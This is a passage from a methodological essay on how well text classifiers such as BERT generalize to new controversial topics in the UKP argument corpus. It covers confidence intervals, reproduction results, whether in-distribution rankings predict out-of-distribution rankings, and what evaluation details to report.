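0.642 ± 2.365 × 0.085/√8, or about 0.57 to 0.71,

where 2.365 is the multiplier that Student's t distribution gives for eight values. The interval for the score on one new topic is wider, because that topic will differ from the average:

0.642 ± 2.365 × 0.085 × √(1 + 1/8), or about 0.43 to 0.85.

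A score of 0.85 would be far above any in-topic score in the table. A score of 0.43 would be less than halfway from the score for always answering "no argument" (0.24) to the in-topic average (0.665). The benchmark therefore provides only limited evidence of how well BERT would do on a new controversial topic.

The calculation assumes that the topics are a random sample of those the system will meet, that their scores are independent, and that the scores follow a normal distribution. These assumptions are only roughly true. The creators of the corpus picked the topics at random, but from online lists of controversies, so the scores provide no evidence about performance on medical abstracts or earnings calls. The scores aren't independent, since any two of the eight models shared six of their seven training topics. The distribution is also lopsided, because the score on abortion is far below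 the rest. The interval for a new topic computed from the other seven scores is 0.53 to 0.81, and the actual score on abortion falls outside it.

A cruder estimate is possible without assuming a normal distribution. If a ninth topic came from the same pool, each of the nine would be equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance that the new topic would score lower than abortion, the lowest of the eight, is therefore about one in nine.

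Testing more topics would make the estimate of the mean score more precise, but it would do much less to narrow the predicted range for a new topic. If scores varied across topics as much as they do now, it would take about 33 topics to estimate the mean to within 0.03. Even with thousands of topics, the interval for a single new one would be about 0.17 on either side of the mean, compared with 0.21 now.

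Comparisons between models are more precise, because both models are tested on the same hard topics. The average topic-by-topic difference between the scores in the table is 0.023, with an interval from about −0.003 to 0.049, which is much narrower than the interval for either score. But the interval includes zero, so these eight topics don't firmly establish that there is a gap in this particular design.

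### What a reproduction found

*Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* is a reproduction of earlier work on the same corpus. In 2019, Reimers and others reported cross-topic scores of 0.613 for BERT-base and 0.633 for BERT-large, each averaged over the eight held-out topics. For the reproduction, Reuver and colleagues reran the original code with ten random seeds. BERT-base averaged 0.617, with a standard deviation of 0.006 between seeds, which is very close to the original score.

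The large version averaged 0.596 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.043. In five of them, it predicted "no argument" for every example from one topic. In the other five, it averaged 0.636. Failed training runs like these might explain ALBERT's strangely low scores, and reporting an average without a spread would hide such failures.

Reuver and colleagues count a result as reproduced if the original score lies within two standard deviations of the new average. Both versions meet this criterion, but it becomes easier to meet as the results get noisier, and the large version passes only because its failed runs inflated the standard deviation. The five good seeds are better evidence that the original score was sound.

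The researchers also trained a support vector machine whose only input is the words in a sentence, regardless of order, with less weight on words found in many sentences. It has no pre-training.

| Held-out topic | Word-based classifier | BERT, base version |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| Cloning | 0.585 | 0.693 |
| Death penalty | 0.482 | 0.562 |
| Gun control | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Marijuana legalization | 0.323 | 0.607 |
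| Minimum wage | 0.615 | 0.670 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.598 | 0.660 |
| School uniforms | 0.576 | 0.678 |

They go too far in attributing BERT's large average lead to the marijuana topic, which accounts for a bit more than a third of it. The lead averages 0.10 over all eight topics and 0.07 over the other seven. Still, BERT's lead on gun control was strikingly small, at only 0.015.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model and held out the same topics, so their scores can be compared with these BERT scores. The averages differ by only 0.025, but the score on marijuana is 0.607 in one study and 0.703 in the other, and the abortion scores differ in the opposite direction (0.533 and 0.473). These differences are several times larger than the variation between seeds. The worst topic also differs: it is abortion in one study and, narrowly, gun control in the other. One known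 difference between the studies is that in the code by Reimers and others, the model's input also includes the topic a sentence is supposed to address. Whatever the cause, a per-topic score reflects the training procedure as well as the topic.

The scores for each label show that BERT's F1 on "no argument" was around 0.80 for every topic, but that it had trouble telling supporting arguments from opposing ones. On abortion, it labelled 44 percent of the supporting arguments as opposing and only 33 percent correctly. On the minimum wage, it labelled 60 percent of both kinds correctly. A new topic would be less of a problem for a tool that only finds arguments than for one that also classifies them as supporting or opposing.

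Some topics may also have less reliable labels. Agreement between the crowd workers and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.889 on school uniforms but 0.576 on the death penalty. A classifier can't be expected to score well against labels that people disagree on, so part of the low score on the death penalty may be due to the labels rather than poor generalization.

### Does the best model in-topic stay the best?

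Labelling texts on new topics is expensive, so a developer might choose a model using in-topic scores alone. Those scores would be enough if the models ranked the same on new topics, however large the gap between in-topic and cross-topic scores. Researchers have mostly used images to study whether rankings stay the same on new data. They call data from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and data from other sources out-of-distribution. In-topic and cross-topic tests are one case of this distinction.

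*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that, on many pairs of datasets, image models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on new data, although accuracy dropped. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into 1 and 98 percent into about 2. On those pairs of datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models tested on a re-collected version of a popular image benchmark, the line explained 99.5 percent of the variation.

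One early exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95 percent accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from 50 to 95 percent on images from a new one.

The two-topic example from the theory section shows how both exceptions and reversals can arise:

| Classifier uses | In-topic accuracy | Accuracy on a new topic |
|---|---|---|
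| Topic only | 70 | 50 |
| Topic, and "because" when the topic is new | 70 | 55 |
| "Because" only | 55 | 55 |

The first two classifiers have the same in-topic score but different scores on the new topic, much like the models on Camelyon17. The third, which ignores the topic, scores 15 points lower than the first in-topic but 5 points higher on the new topic.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in practice. On Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of existing networks for one to ten passes through the data, and longer training tended to raise accuracy on familiar hospitals while lowering it on the new one. They saw inverse patterns to varying extents on four of five further datasets, including a text dataset, WildTime-arXiv. They also explain why others had missed these patterns.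 When they kept only the networks trained for ten passes and plotted them together, the pattern disappeared. Many studies pick each model by its in-distribution score, and so discard the models that would reveal the trade-off.

Noisy labels can cause reversals too. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading cue, and corrupted the labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that had memorised the corrupted labels perfectly, those with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean or when training stopped early. The UKP labels are far less noisy, so I wouldn't expect as strong an effect there.

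In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting reliance on a spurious cue, so it means little that straight lines are common on them and reversals rare. They derive conditions under which new data can expose this reliance. Most of the benchmarks they audited still show a straight line between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, which suggests that the cue never changes in a way that hurts accuracy. Cross-topic tests may have a milder version of this problem. On a new topic, the old topic words mostly disappear instead of pointing to the wrong label, so a classifier that relied on them loses its advantage but isn't misled.

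Averages can also hide reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied benchmarks where accuracy on new data rises in a straight line with in-distribution accuracy. They searched for groups of examples on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, and some of the groups they found made up more than half of the new data. A search for such groups will usually find some, so the finding is worrying because of the groups' size and coherence. Dividing the data by topic is safer because nobody chose the topics after seeing the errors.

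There is little direct evidence on whether text classifiers keep their ranking on new topics. Waldis and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the UKP corpus, and the rank correlation between the models' in-topic and cross-topic scores is 0.5. Without ALBERT, which came last on both, it is 0. Among their eight probes, the correlation is 0.67. In-topic scores seem good enough to rule out poor models, but not to choose among the good ones.

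### One new test may not predict another

A good cross-topic score on one set of topics might not carry over to another set either. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* using language inference, the task of judging how two sentences relate. They fine-tuned two families of language models on 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven other datasets at many points during training.

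Scores on two out-of-distribution datasets tend to rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score at the same moment and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. For example, if the predicted scores on two datasets are 75 and 60 percent and the actual scores are 78 and 58 percent, the differences are +3 and −2 points. They then correlated these differences for each pair of datasets.

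The correlation between scores on different datasets was inconsistent, and for the same two datasets it could be positive for one model and negative for another. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0 percent on one new dataset and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing gives 50 percent. The datasets differ in much more than topic, and the correlations were measured over the course of each model's training, not across finished models. Even so, a developer with one cross-topic result should be cautious about calling a model robust.

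### Can new data reveal a shortcut at all?

Even a reliable drop in score on new data would leave open whether a shortcut caused it. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked this for question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. They ranked ten models trained on the SQuAD dataset, first in the usual way, by score on five other datasets, and then by how much the models relied on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and calculated how far accuracy fell from the first group to the second.

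They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

| Test data | Agreement with the shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Ten models make 45 pairs, so the ordinary SQuAD test put about 38 pairs in the same order as the shortcut ranking. NaturalQuestions put about 25 in the same order, barely more than expected by chance. The differences among the top four rows come to two or three pairs and could easily be chance, but the lower agreement in the bottom two rows is harder to attribute to chance. A developer who picked the winner on NaturalQuestions would have got a model whose accuracy fell by 4.65 percent on average when the shortcuts didn't work. The best model's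 accuracy fell by 3.61 percent, and that model tied for first place on plain SQuAD.

One reason may be that the datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA or SearchQA, it relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. If a shortcut also works on the new data, relying on it raises the out-of-distribution score. Similarly, a topic word like "criminals" can help a classifier with both the death penalty and gun control.

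The comparison favored SQuAD, because the researchers measured the shortcuts on the same validation questions that gave the in-distribution score. Also, none of the five shortcuts concerns topic. So the study shows only that researchers need to check whether each cross-topic test detects reliance on topic words, which hardly anyone has done. It doesn't show that these tests fail to detect it.

### What to report

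In-topic and cross-topic scores are most useful when reported together, with the number of training topics, the amount of training data and the mix of labels for each. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a 2-point gap between the scores in one test conflicts with a 10-point gap in another.

Scores for each topic should come next, with the number of seeds and any failed runs. Researchers have to compute these scores anyway, and readers can use them to work out intervals like those above.

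The score on the worst topic deserves separate mention, because a user may well encounter a similar topic. It should be reported with the number of topics, since the lowest of 50 scores will usually be lower than the lowest of eight. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues suggest a harsher test, which trains a model on one topic, tests it on another, and takes the worst result over all such pairs. Eight topics give 56 ordered pairs. This is a useful stress test, but each model learns from a single topic, and few developers would train on only one topic if they had seven available.

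Readers also need to know how different the test topics are from the training topics. Researchers can report each test topic's similarity to the closest training topic, measured with sentence representations as in HITS, and name the method, because different methods give different results. Similarity cannot replace labelled test data. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) found that methods for predicting accuracy without labels often rank datasets unreliably, even when their predictions correlate with accuracy overall.

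The last item is a baseline that uses only topic words. One way to build it is to compute each word's log-odds ratio on the training data, keep only the most topic-specific words, and train a simple classifier on them. If the baseline scores close to the full model in-topic, the in-topic score is no evidence that the full model learned anything beyond topic words. If the baseline also does well on new topics, either the training topics leak into the test data or the words carry real information about the label, and someone has to read the texts to find out which.

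The word-based classifier in the reproduction comes close to this, though it also uses words like "because". Trained on abortion alone, it scored 0.595 on that topic, above BERT's 0.571 in the other study after training on all eight topics. When abortion was the held-out topic, the word-based classifier scored 0.463.
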